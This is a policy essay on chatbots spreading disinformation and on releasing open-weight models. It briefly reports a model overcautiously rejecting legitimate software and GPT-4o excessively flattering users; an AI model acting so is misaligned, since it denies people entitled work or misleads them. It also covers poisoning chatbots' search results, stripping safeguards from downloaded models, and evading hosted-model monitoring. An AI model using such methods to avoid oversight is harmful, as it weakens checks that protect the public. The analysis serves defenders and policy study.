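The company NewsGuard reported that, in a 2025 test, chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. This network of pro-Russian websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. They object that NewsGuard asked obscure questions and didn't separate answers that repeated a claim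 from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

A similar objection applies to the 70% in the newer brief. It is fairer to compare the 5% with the share of answers that stated a claim as true, which was 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining gap. Alyukov and colleagues included some claims that the media had widely debunked, and the chatbots almost never cited the Pravda network when answering those. Nearly all of the 34 answers that cited it were about narrow details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered.

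Other tests have counted sources instead of false claims. In one, described in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. The Odessa Journal reports that about 18% of the answers cited Russian state-linked sources, including just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about 25% of answers to manipulative ones. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) found such sources among the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. A chatbot that seems safe in English may therefore be less safe in another language.

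A model can give different answers even when its searches return the same source. In *A sanctioned site's arguments in an AI answer about Armenia's election* (2026), Policy Genome describes asking Mistral Medium 3.5 the same question repeatedly in Russian. Two of the searches returned the same article from a site under EU sanctions. One answer repeated the article's arguments in the same order as if they were the model's own, while the other attributed them to "some analysts" and sided with international observers.

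Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of gaps in reliable coverage, and find little evidence that Russia has successfully manipulated the models. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor, for Wikipedia-style sites meant to shape what chatbots tell people. Both findings can be true, because an operator can deliberately fill gaps in coverage. But the plans don't show that the sites worked, and Alyukov and colleagues warn that the people running such campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

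### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz in the previous election cycle.

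The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether Talarico had faced an accusation of sexual abuse. AI Overview, the written answer Google shows with its search results, also repeated it, though the pages it cited didn't mention the matter. This was a breaking-news data void, and it was already closing. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), a fact check dated the same day as NewsGuard's finding, reports that the real man whose name the video used said he wasn't the person in it.

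The case shows that major chatbots could still pick up a new falsehood two weeks before an election, even though both companies had announced election safeguards in September. But the planted item was a video, so the case isn't evidence that text written by a language model can spread this way.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, argues that chatbots help such content reach a much broader audience than any social media meme could. That goes beyond the evidence, because the only published count is of the audience on X, not of people who asked a chatbot about Talarico. Those who asked had probably heard the accusation already. The more likely harm is that chatbots seemed to confirm the story to people who were trying to check it. Brandt also says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was deliberately targeting chatbots.

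### Blocking, citing and warning

One remedy is to exclude sites with a record of propaganda. The developers of TildeOpen, a European language model, removed sanctioned domains and the Pravda network from its training data. Chatbots could apply a similar list to their search results, but many evidently don't. The EU blocked the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, yet The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders could still get content from sanctioned outlets through most chatbots. In July, Euronews (2026) reported on a study by the think tank Demos in which chatbots such as Gemini cited another sanctioned outlet, including in support of a claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

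The Global Disinformation Index tested a list of 191 sites with Claude. Without the list, these sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but a claim can easily spread to sites that aren't on any list. The Talarico accusation started with a video on X, so a list of propaganda sites might not have stopped it.

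Removing every false page wouldn't make AI search systems' answers reliable, because true pages can mislead them too. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search systems access to additional documents that were true but answered slightly different questions from the ones users asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average.

Chatbots could also link each claim to its source. This helps readers who follow the links, but the Global Disinformation Index says that 60% of searches now end without a click. Links can also make a bad source look respectable. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited the Pravda network without supporting the false claim, and a third of these presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The answer itself therefore needs to include a description of the kind of source it uses.

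When little has been written about a topic, a chatbot could decline to answer or warn the user. Brandt favours warnings. So do Alyukov and colleagues, who suggest that search engines pass on their own warnings about data voids to chatbots. Such warnings would be useful even when nobody has planted false text. *The Rise of AI Search* describes how Perplexity and the Arc search engine confidently explained a made-up "Jevin's theory of social echoes" and gave bogus references.

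Models can also be too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was never misled by the planted pages in Chen and colleagues' main test, also rejected a legitimate piece of software in 8 of 10 trials where nobody had planted anything. A chatbot that declined to answer whenever it found only one source would be useless for much local news. Claude Sonnet 5 handled a question about Volnoye better by reporting the claim, naming who made it and adding that no independent source had confirmed it. But it stated a contested or false claim as true in a fifth of its answers, so it can't yet do this reliably.

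## What open weights add to the risk

The developer of a hosted model can refuse a request, log it and ban the account that made it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up most of that control. The public may not see more disinformation as a result, because a propagandist who couldn't download one model might download another, use a hosted one or hire writers.

### What a developer can no longer do

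According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), open models are available to more people than closed ones, and users can alter them and run them on their own machines. The developer can neither withdraw them nor see what people do with them.

When people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer has no record of requests to search for signs of a campaign and no accounts to ban. It can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that people who misuse a model have a good reason to keep the old version.

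The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall a bad release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

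Some control remains after a model's weights are released. Many people run open models through cloud services, and Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosting companies know which models they are running and might agree to some monitoring. The largest open models also need a lot of hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. That is less of a barrier to propaganda, which doesn't need the largest models.

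Users can also train the safeguards out of a downloaded copy. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and thousands of text models already circulate with theirs disabled. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team can alter a model and share the result.

Removing safeguards from open models probably matters less for disinformation than for weapons. The most compliant open model in *InfoOps Bench* already fulfilled about nine in ten requests, so removing its safeguards could add little. Removing them would make a bigger difference to a model that usually refuses.

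Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more durable defences for open models. Casper and colleagues report that this can work for whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Disinformation is close to the worst case for this method, because producing it takes little more than the ability to write plausible prose, which any useful language model needs.

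### Harm with the release minus harm without it

By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* could describe a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

The second term is harder to estimate because nobody can observe a world in which the release didn't happen. An analyst also has to decide what the developer would have done instead, such as offering the same model as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

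"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" breaks the analysis of misuse risk into six steps and uses them to assess earlier studies. For disinformation, it assesses Musser's estimate of how much money propagandists could save on writing by using language models.

| Step | What an analyst has to establish | How Kapoor and colleagues judged Musser's study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear: propagandists could produce content cheaply |
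| 2. Existing risk | How much harm people do without open models | Partial: examples and numbers of posts, but not their effect on society |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm, and how well | Missing: mentions efforts by platforms and developers without assessing them |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | Whether open models cause harm beyond what steps 2 and 3 would lead one to expect | Missing: shows cheaper writing, but not that the text works or gets past defences |
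| 5. Ease of defence | How far new or better defences could reduce the added risk | Partial: covers monitoring of hosted models, but not what platforms could do |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer depends on | Clear |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that Musser's study did not, on its own, show that open models increase the harm from disinformation, which leaves the question open. They also say that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. That is fair to Musser, who set out to estimate the cost of writing and said so.

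"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found gaps in six. It also analyzed two cases itself, judging that as of early 2024 the added risk from open models was low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. It did no such analysis of its own for disinformation, so it does not show that open models add little to that risk.

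The six steps don't favour either answer, even though several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and Kapoor and Narayanan had argued a year earlier that cheaper text would change little. The steps leave out the benefits of release, as the paper acknowledges, and they can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

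In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that its model refused to help. At the end of October the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

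OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag named in the report on several platforms, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. None of the material seemed to come from OpenAI's models, so the campaign appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

It was part of a much larger effort that the user called "cyber special operations". The user said 300 people in one province worked on this effort. They used AI for monitoring, translation and writing, and seem to have relied mostly on open-weight models running on their own computers. The user mentioned experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

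This case is reasonable evidence for the view that refusals achieve little while open models are available, but the public knows about it only because the user also relied on a hosted model. The status reports that the user pasted into ChatGPT described staff, fake accounts and dozens of tactics, including a false announcement that a Chinese dissident had died. OpenAI matched some of these claims to real posts, banned the account and published its findings. If the user had edited the reports with a local model, OpenAI would not have seen them.

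The case is weaker evidence about open weights than it first appears. OpenAI couldn't confirm what the user said about local models, and it didn't establish that one of them wrote the posts about Takaichi, which an organisation with hundreds of staff could have written by hand. Chinese police might well have got access to Chinese models even if the developers had never released them. Publishing the weights may not have helped this user at all, though it could greatly help a small group that no developer would give access to.

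The campaign also reached almost nobody. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the campaign's most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. This defence doesn't depend on which model wrote the posts, and the takedowns are the sort of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues found missing at their third step.

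### A network that runs its own model

There is better evidence that an open model wrote the text on CopyCop's websites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that this Russian network very likely uses altered copies of an American open-weight model on its own servers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the websites, had complained publicly that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news.

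By running its own model, the network avoided companies that could refuse its requests or ban it. It began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which it had never used before. But the alterations probably made the model less reliable. Some articles went online with garbled text from the model about the task still in them, which helped investigators work out how the network operated. Investigators could also trace the websites through shared servers, so they didn't need a developer's logs.

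Recorded Future rates CopyCop's reach at 3 or 4 on the Breakout Scale, with an earlier case at 5. The machine-written articles probably contributed little to that reach. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished news from elsewhere. The network's successes came from deepfakes, fake interviews and long dossiers about politicians, which friendly influencers shared. The rewritten news made the websites look like working newspapers. A hosted model would probably have rewritten much of it too, at least until somebody noticed and closed the account.

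### The case against release

Seger and colleagues accept that open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, but they argue that some later models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find its flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models improve, because safety research is slow, a model's faults are often hard to fix, and nobody can make sure that a fix reaches every copy.

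They are mainly worried about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, but they also list persuasive, personalised disinformation at scale among the abilities that could cause extreme harm. In later experiments, personalising an argument added little to its effect, which makes that example less convincing. But the comparison with software is even less reassuring for disinformation than for hacking, because there is no fault to fix when a model that can write a good leaflet for a charity can also write one for a propagandist.

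Casper and colleagues' review appeared in August 2026. Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who had led or nearly led the opposing papers of 2023 and 2024, were among its co-authors. The review sets out 16 unsolved technical problems and doesn't argue for or against openness in general. Several of the problems arise because nobody can track an open model once it has spread. This makes it hard to learn how people use such models, and so to compare their harms with their benefits.

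The marginal risk framework requires evidence of harm, which open release makes difficult to collect. If a hosted model's developer searches its logs properly and finds few campaigns, that is some reassurance. If nobody reports campaigns that use a particular open model, there may be none, or nobody may have been in a position to notice. Proof of harm may therefore be harder to get than people realise when they demand it before restricting a release. Their opponents can't treat the missing evidence as a sign of hidden harm either, since a campaign that reached many people would leave traces on the platforms where they saw it.

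### "Others are available already"

Developers can defend a release by pointing out that people can already download something similar. OpenAI made this argument carefully in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its study for the release of gpt-oss. Because OpenAI would not be able to intervene after the release, it gave more weight than before to how the model's harmful capabilities compared with those of existing technology. It compared gpt-oss with other models, including three open ones from Chinese developers.

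An invented example shows why the reasoning is attractive. Suppose that propaganda misleads the following numbers of people each year, and that models A and B are equally good:

| Open models available | People misled in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| A only | 12,000 |
| A and B | 12,050 |

If A is already out, the marginal risk of releasing B is 50 more people misled (12,050 − 12,000), because almost everyone who would misuse B is already misusing A. If A didn't exist, releasing B would mislead 2,000 more people.

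Now suppose that neither company has released its model, and each expects the other to do so. Each calculates a marginal risk of 50 more people misled and releases its model. Together they have accepted responsibility for misleading 100 people, but their releases mislead 2,050. Both companies did the arithmetic correctly, but each treated the other's decision as fixed.

Judging each new model only against those already available also fails over time. If every release raises the harm by 2%, each one looks acceptable, yet after 35 releases the total harm has doubled. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and "bad risk management policy". It accepts that the comparison can be useful, but not as the only test. Open weights make the problem worse because released models can't be withdrawn, so the comparison can never become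 stricter. If all models were hosted, developers could withdraw the riskier ones and compare new models with those that remained. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up, and advise developers to review the total periodically.

The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A single developer with no influence over its competitors can fairly say that B adds 50. A government considering a rule for both companies should use 2,050, because the rule would bind both, though even a government can't undo the release of A once people have downloaded it. Models that write fluent falsehoods have been freely available since LLaMA leaked in 2023, so there is a strong argument that releasing another model with the same abilities adds little to the risk of disinformation. That argument is much weaker for a model that can do something no earlier open model could.

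### How far behind open models are

Open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a public closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. The lag can be longer for particular skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at 6 to 7 months for hacking and related work.

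A release adds less risk if a competitor would soon have published an equally good model anyway. If people use a company's model to mislead 2,000 more people a year, and a competitor would have published its equivalent three months later, the company's decision accounts for about 500 of those misled. This is the argument from availability again, applied to models that don't exist yet, and it has the same weakness if every company relies on it.

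The lag also determines how useful it is to monitor hosted models. With the figures used earlier, generating and checking one machine-written post costs 9.8 cents. If nine in ten of a hosted model's posts are usable, each usable post costs 10.9 cents. Bans raise that cost, but once it reaches the cost of the propagandist's next best option, the propagandist switches and better monitoring doesn't raise their costs any further.

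| Next best option | Cost of a usable post | Most that bans can add to the cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 44 cents | $3.3 million |
| An open model half as reliable | 21.8 cents | $1.1 million |
| An open model 90% as reliable | 12.1 cents | $120,000 |
| An equally reliable open model | 10.9 cents | Nothing |

These figures come from a single set of assumptions, but Musser's own estimates follow the same pattern, with a maximum of roughly $3.5 million when the propagandist has no open model available. The first usable open model accounts for most of the loss in monitoring's effectiveness, and later ones reduce it by less and less. For short posts, today's open models are probably close to the bottom row. An open release also makes little difference if monitoring was already poor, because Musser found that catching fewer than one output in a thousand adds almost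 nothing to a propagandist's costs.

In September 2026, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with less training to refuse scored about 90% on Anthropic's simulations of whole influence campaigns. If open models are two to six months behind in this skill too, one could match that score by the spring of 2027. This is a guess, because general indices don't measure campaign work. The first open model with that ability would add far more risk than another model that writes fluent posts, because people would not already have something similar.

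Tse and colleagues recommend basing pre-release checks on a model's distance from the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, and one well below them would get a lighter review. This is sensible if developers have limited time for testing, but the frontier moves quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind the frontier, yet no public model had reached the model's score before September. If it would have needed the strictest checks then, the existence of a better closed model hasn't made it safer to publish now.

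## The benefits of open release and how developers have weighed them

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to weigh the benefits against the added risk. People who count only the harm that a release adds to what already exists should count the benefits in the same way. When dozens of similar open models are already available, one more adds little for either propagandists or researchers who study lying in models. The first open model able to run a whole influence campaign would be far more dangerous than its predecessors, but also far more useful to people building defences against such campaigns.

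A benefit also counts in favour of publishing the weights only if more limited access wouldn't provide it.

### What each benefit requires

Casper and colleagues describe innovation, safety research, flexible use and wider access as clear benefits of open-weight models. They mostly assume these benefits, since their subject is how to manage the risks. The evidence is better for some benefits than for others, and several don't require open weights.

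| Benefit | Least access that provides it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning models to learn how they lie | A hosted model | Several studies worked this way |
| Examining models' internal activity as they lie | Weights, or special access from the developer | Most studies used open weights |
| Repeating a test exactly | Weights, or a hosted version that never changes | ChatGPT changed between two runs of one test |
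| Training detectors of machine-written text | The model's output | Detectors trained on output alone work well |
| Keeping text private from the developer | Weights | Follows from running the model locally |
| Competition | Weights | Open rivals exist, but their effect is hard to measure |
| Use where no hosted service is available | Weights of a model small enough to run | Examples, mostly of small models |

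Research on lying needs access to both hosted and open models. Pacchiardi and colleagues built their lie detector by questioning GPT-3.5, a hosted model, and used open models mainly to check that it worked beyond GPT-3.5. Probes need a model's activations, which hosted services don't normally provide. Cooney and colleagues could compare lie detectors on 31 models because they had the weights of each one. Developers could give selected researchers the same access privately, but a comparison on that scale would require an agreement with each company.

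Such agreements take time to negotiate. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe extensive negotiations to share the model with just four organisations. They concluded that no standard arrangement would suit everyone. Publishing the weights avoids most of this negotiation, though Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers still impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety tests.

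Open weights also let researchers repeat a test on the same model. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* reports that ChatGPT refused or added a warning 25 times in 120 in a preliminary experiment in March 2023, and 15 times in the final one. The researchers think OpenAI had changed the model in between. Someone checking the first result would have got a different answer without knowing whether the researchers had made a mistake. A downloaded model stays the same until its user alters it. A hosting company could offer the same stability by keeping old versions running, but researchers would depend on the company to keep doing so.

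Users can keep their work private from a model's developer only if they have the weights, or at least a copy of the model that the developer can't monitor. A reporter, for example, can use a local model to summarise leaked documents without sending them to a company. The same privacy also prevents the developer from seeing what a propagandist does with a local model.

The competition argument for open release is about power as well as prices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, warns that a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, could decide how AI develops and whose values it reflects. Publishing weights lets other people adapt a model, as researchers did when they turned LLaMA into Vicuna. But the original company still chose what the model learned, and Solaiman notes that even large companies' open-source projects mostly serve those companies' interests.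 The best open models are close enough to the best closed ones to give customers a real alternative, though it is harder to tell how much customers gain from having one.

People without a reliable connection, or in places that hosted services don't cover, can use a model only if it runs on hardware they have. The company Hugging Face had the smallest version of GPT-2 running on iPhones in 2019. Today's best open models are far too large for that, so people who need to work offline often have to accept a weaker one. Unfortunately, the small models that bring this benefit to the most people are also the easiest for a small group of propagandists to run, and even a weak model is good enough for most propaganda.

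### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first weighed these questions in public in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the other three in order of size, in May, August and November.

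Many researchers initially objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academics who study language as largely negative. These academics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. But MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers called the decision a smart precaution.

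OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse. It considered amateurs with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam bot, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. Its staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no evidence that anyone was writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted these discussions, which had declined by May.

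They also acknowledged that watching forums wouldn't reveal what states were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring therefore gave less reassurance about states, which could do more damage than the people using those forums.

Two of OpenAI's partners studied how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned it on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly learned to produce text reflecting each ideology. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* story, picked the most readable results and asked people whether the text was credible. People found text from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time and text from the two largest versions credible around 75% of the time, about the same as for real *Times* articles.

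In a follow-up study without hand-picked text, participants often explained away errors in what they read. The two largest versions differed less than the middle two did, so the November release seems to have added little to what people could already do with the August one. But OpenAI had also released the August version, which makes this an early example of a developer taking small steps that each look safe compared with the last.

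OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing the largest version of GPT-2. It had found little evidence of misuse, and people were using the smaller versions to correct grammar, complete code and make games. Its best detector recognised the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy. Withholding the model would also have achieved little by then, since students at Brown University had already published a similar one, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich who had also copied GPT-2 decided not to publish after talking to other researchers.

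The last reason was probably the strongest. A developer can't keep a technology away from propagandists if students can rebuild it.

But the lack of misuse was weak evidence about stronger models. GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably, so a propagandist had little reason to use it. OpenAI wrote in August that the problems of large models would grow over time, and in November that it expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable. Detection also got harder as models grew larger, with a simple detector correctly recognising 88% of texts from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% from the largest.

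OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service in 2020, so it evidently didn't regard its release of GPT-2 as a precedent for stronger models. Solaiman's review of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that large companies kept most of their powerful language models closed after GPT-2.

### Reasons for publishing tools that write falsehoods

Academic researchers have had to make similar decisions about whether to publish smaller things, such as a specialised model, a set of prompts or a collection of false articles. Most chose to publish, and their reasons often come up in arguments about releasing much stronger models.

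One reason for open release is that defenders need the generator to build good detectors. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and outlet. Readers rated propaganda from real websites 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness on average, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it. Zellers and colleagues nevertheless planned to release Grover, because a detector built from it distinguished its articles from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative.

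Grover had an unusual advantage in this test because the detector started from an earlier saved copy of the same model that wrote the articles. But OpenAI's 95% detector for GPT-2 used RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to write text, and it beat detectors of similar size built from GPT-2 itself. To train such a detector, people needed examples of GPT-2's writing but not its weights. OpenAI had published examples from all four versions in May, six months before it released the largest.

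Later results also suggest that defenders can train good detectors on a model's output without having its weights. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* tested old and new detectors on articles from ten models, all newer than GPT-2. Grover had an AUC of 0.59, little better than guessing, and OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 scored 0.68. A detector trained on ChatGPT's output scored 0.97, although OpenAI has never published ChatGPT's weights. The good detectors in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* were also trained on output from a hosted model, GPT-3.5. Zellers and colleagues were right that defenders need access to current generators, but a hosted service can usually provide it.

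Models that a propagandist has altered are harder to prepare for. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed most texts from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, but it still flagged a few and almost never flagged human writing. That difference can be enough to expose a network. If Grover flagged 2% of a propaganda site's articles and 0.1% of an honest newspaper's, then out of 500 articles from each, it would flag about ten from the propaganda site and probably none or one from the newspaper. To detect more of these texts, defenders need to make altered models of their own. They can sometimes do this through a hosted service, as Dawkins and colleagues did when they trained GPT-4o on real tweets, but the company may not allow them to train its model on propaganda.

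A second reason for publishing is that anyone could easily make the same thing. Pan and colleagues planned to release the weights of their model for falsifying Wikipedia passages, and argued that secrecy was pointless because they had built it from BART, a small model that was already public. Pacchiardi and colleagues expected bad actors to find their prompts without help. Both arguments are convincing for that work, but not for a strong general model that nobody else has released, because very few groups could afford to train one. If somebody else has released an equally strong model, the reason for publishing becomes that such models are already available.

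Pan and colleagues also cited the release of Grover as a precedent, as did the researchers who published their GPT-3.5 documents. The precedent adds little to the case for release, because Grover's release was justified only if Zellers and colleagues had good reasons for it, and those reasons may not apply to a different model.

Some researchers have also argued that their material has little malicious use. Pacchiardi and colleagues' data trains models to give false answers to factual questions, such as sums, and a propagandist could easily produce such answers without it. Pan and colleagues said that their model wasn't specialised in hoaxes or propaganda, which is somewhat less reassuring because their own experiments showed that its false passages could mislead question-answering systems. Both arguments depend on the material being narrow, so they don't apply to a general model that can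 write almost anything.

*Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* released its 1,200 articles, citing the security engineering motto that "security through obscurity is NOT security". That reasoning holds for the articles, which anyone could have generated very cheaply. But the motto is a warning against relying on a secret design, because attackers tend to work out how a system functions, and it doesn't apply to secrets such as passwords. The weights of a strong model are more like a password, since knowing how the model works doesn't let people reproduce them cheaply. People can steal or leak weights, as happened with LLaMA, so secrecy offers only limited protection, though that may still be worth having.

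The same researchers argued that the public has a right to know what these models can do. This applies even more to strong models, but developers and outside testers can inform the public by publishing test results without releasing the weights.

### Between open and closed

Developers have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 before moving to Hugging Face, arranges the options on a scale, from models that outsiders may not even know exist to models they can download in full, along with the training data. The developers of many open-weight models keep the training data private. This hinders research on lying, because researchers with the data could check whether a model had ever seen the fact it got wrong.

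Four options between these extremes matter most for disinformation.

| Option | What the developer keeps | What is lost or left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights in stages | The chance to stop before the next stage | Nobody can recall the earlier stages, and honest users have to wait |
| Give vetted people the weights | A say in who uses the model | Outsiders depend on the developer's choices, and a single leak makes the model public |
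| Host the model and monitor its use | Logs, bans and the ability to correct or withdraw the model | Users lose privacy, and researchers usually can't see inside the model |
| Publish the weights after testing for misuse | Evidence gathered while it can still change its mind | Control ends at release, and the tests may have missed something |

Leaks are a serious problem for vetted access, as Meta found with LLaMA. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI began offering it as a hosted service. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-2, every additional partner helps with the research but also makes a leak more likely. The developer also has a conflict of interest when it chooses who may study its product, because it may prefer sympathetic researchers.

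A developer can stage a release by size or by access. OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 first, so it spent most of the nine months watching how people used weaker models. It had no logs of that use, so it had to search public forums. A developer that first offers the full model as a hosted service can watch people use the same model it plans to publish. It can also let users fine-tune the model on its servers, as Casper and colleagues suggest, to learn what they do when they can alter it. But a careful propagandist who knows the weights are coming can wait for them.

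Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises. A developer could split a model so that part runs on the user's computer and part on a server. Researchers have studied this mostly as a way to keep users' text private or to run large models on small devices. But sending data back and forth slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encryption could let a developer hand out a model that works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

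Casper and colleagues estimate that undoing even fairly durable safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Before release, a developer should therefore test versions of the model that it has deliberately altered, as well as the version it plans to publish. OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss, but its study covered biology and hacking, not disinformation.

None of these options would prevent much disinformation if the model writes no better than the open models people already have. They are more useful for a model that can run a campaign by itself. Anthropic's simulations couldn't show whether such a model would persuade real people. A hosted trial with good monitoring might provide some evidence before the developer makes a decision it can't reverse.

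### What developers report and what the law asks

Few developers have explained their decisions as fully as OpenAI did in 2019. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most-downloaded language model from each of ten organisations, all released in 2025, and looked for five kinds of safety measure that matter especially for open-weight models.

| Safety measure | Reports that mention it |
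|---|---|
| Choosing training data with safety in mind | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist later alteration | 0 of 10 |
| Testing deliberately altered versions | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Making copies of the model traceable | 0 of 10 |

The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mention none of the five measures, though a developer may take a measure without reporting it. Several of these companies publish separate filters to block harmful requests, but anyone running the model can turn those off. The table also covers safety in general, so a developer could take all five measures without testing whether its model writes propaganda.

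Some developers have begun to say more. In 2026, Z.ai helped write a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, a year after its GLM-4.5 report left out all five measures. But independent tests such as *InfoOps Bench* are more informative about disinformation than a general framework, because they measure how often a particular model complies with requests to produce it.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats some open models more leniently than closed ones. Developers of free and open-source general-purpose models can skip part of the required documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose this exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", and the Act's preamble lists making disinformation easier as one example of such a risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the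 risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code that the European Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply also calls for them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

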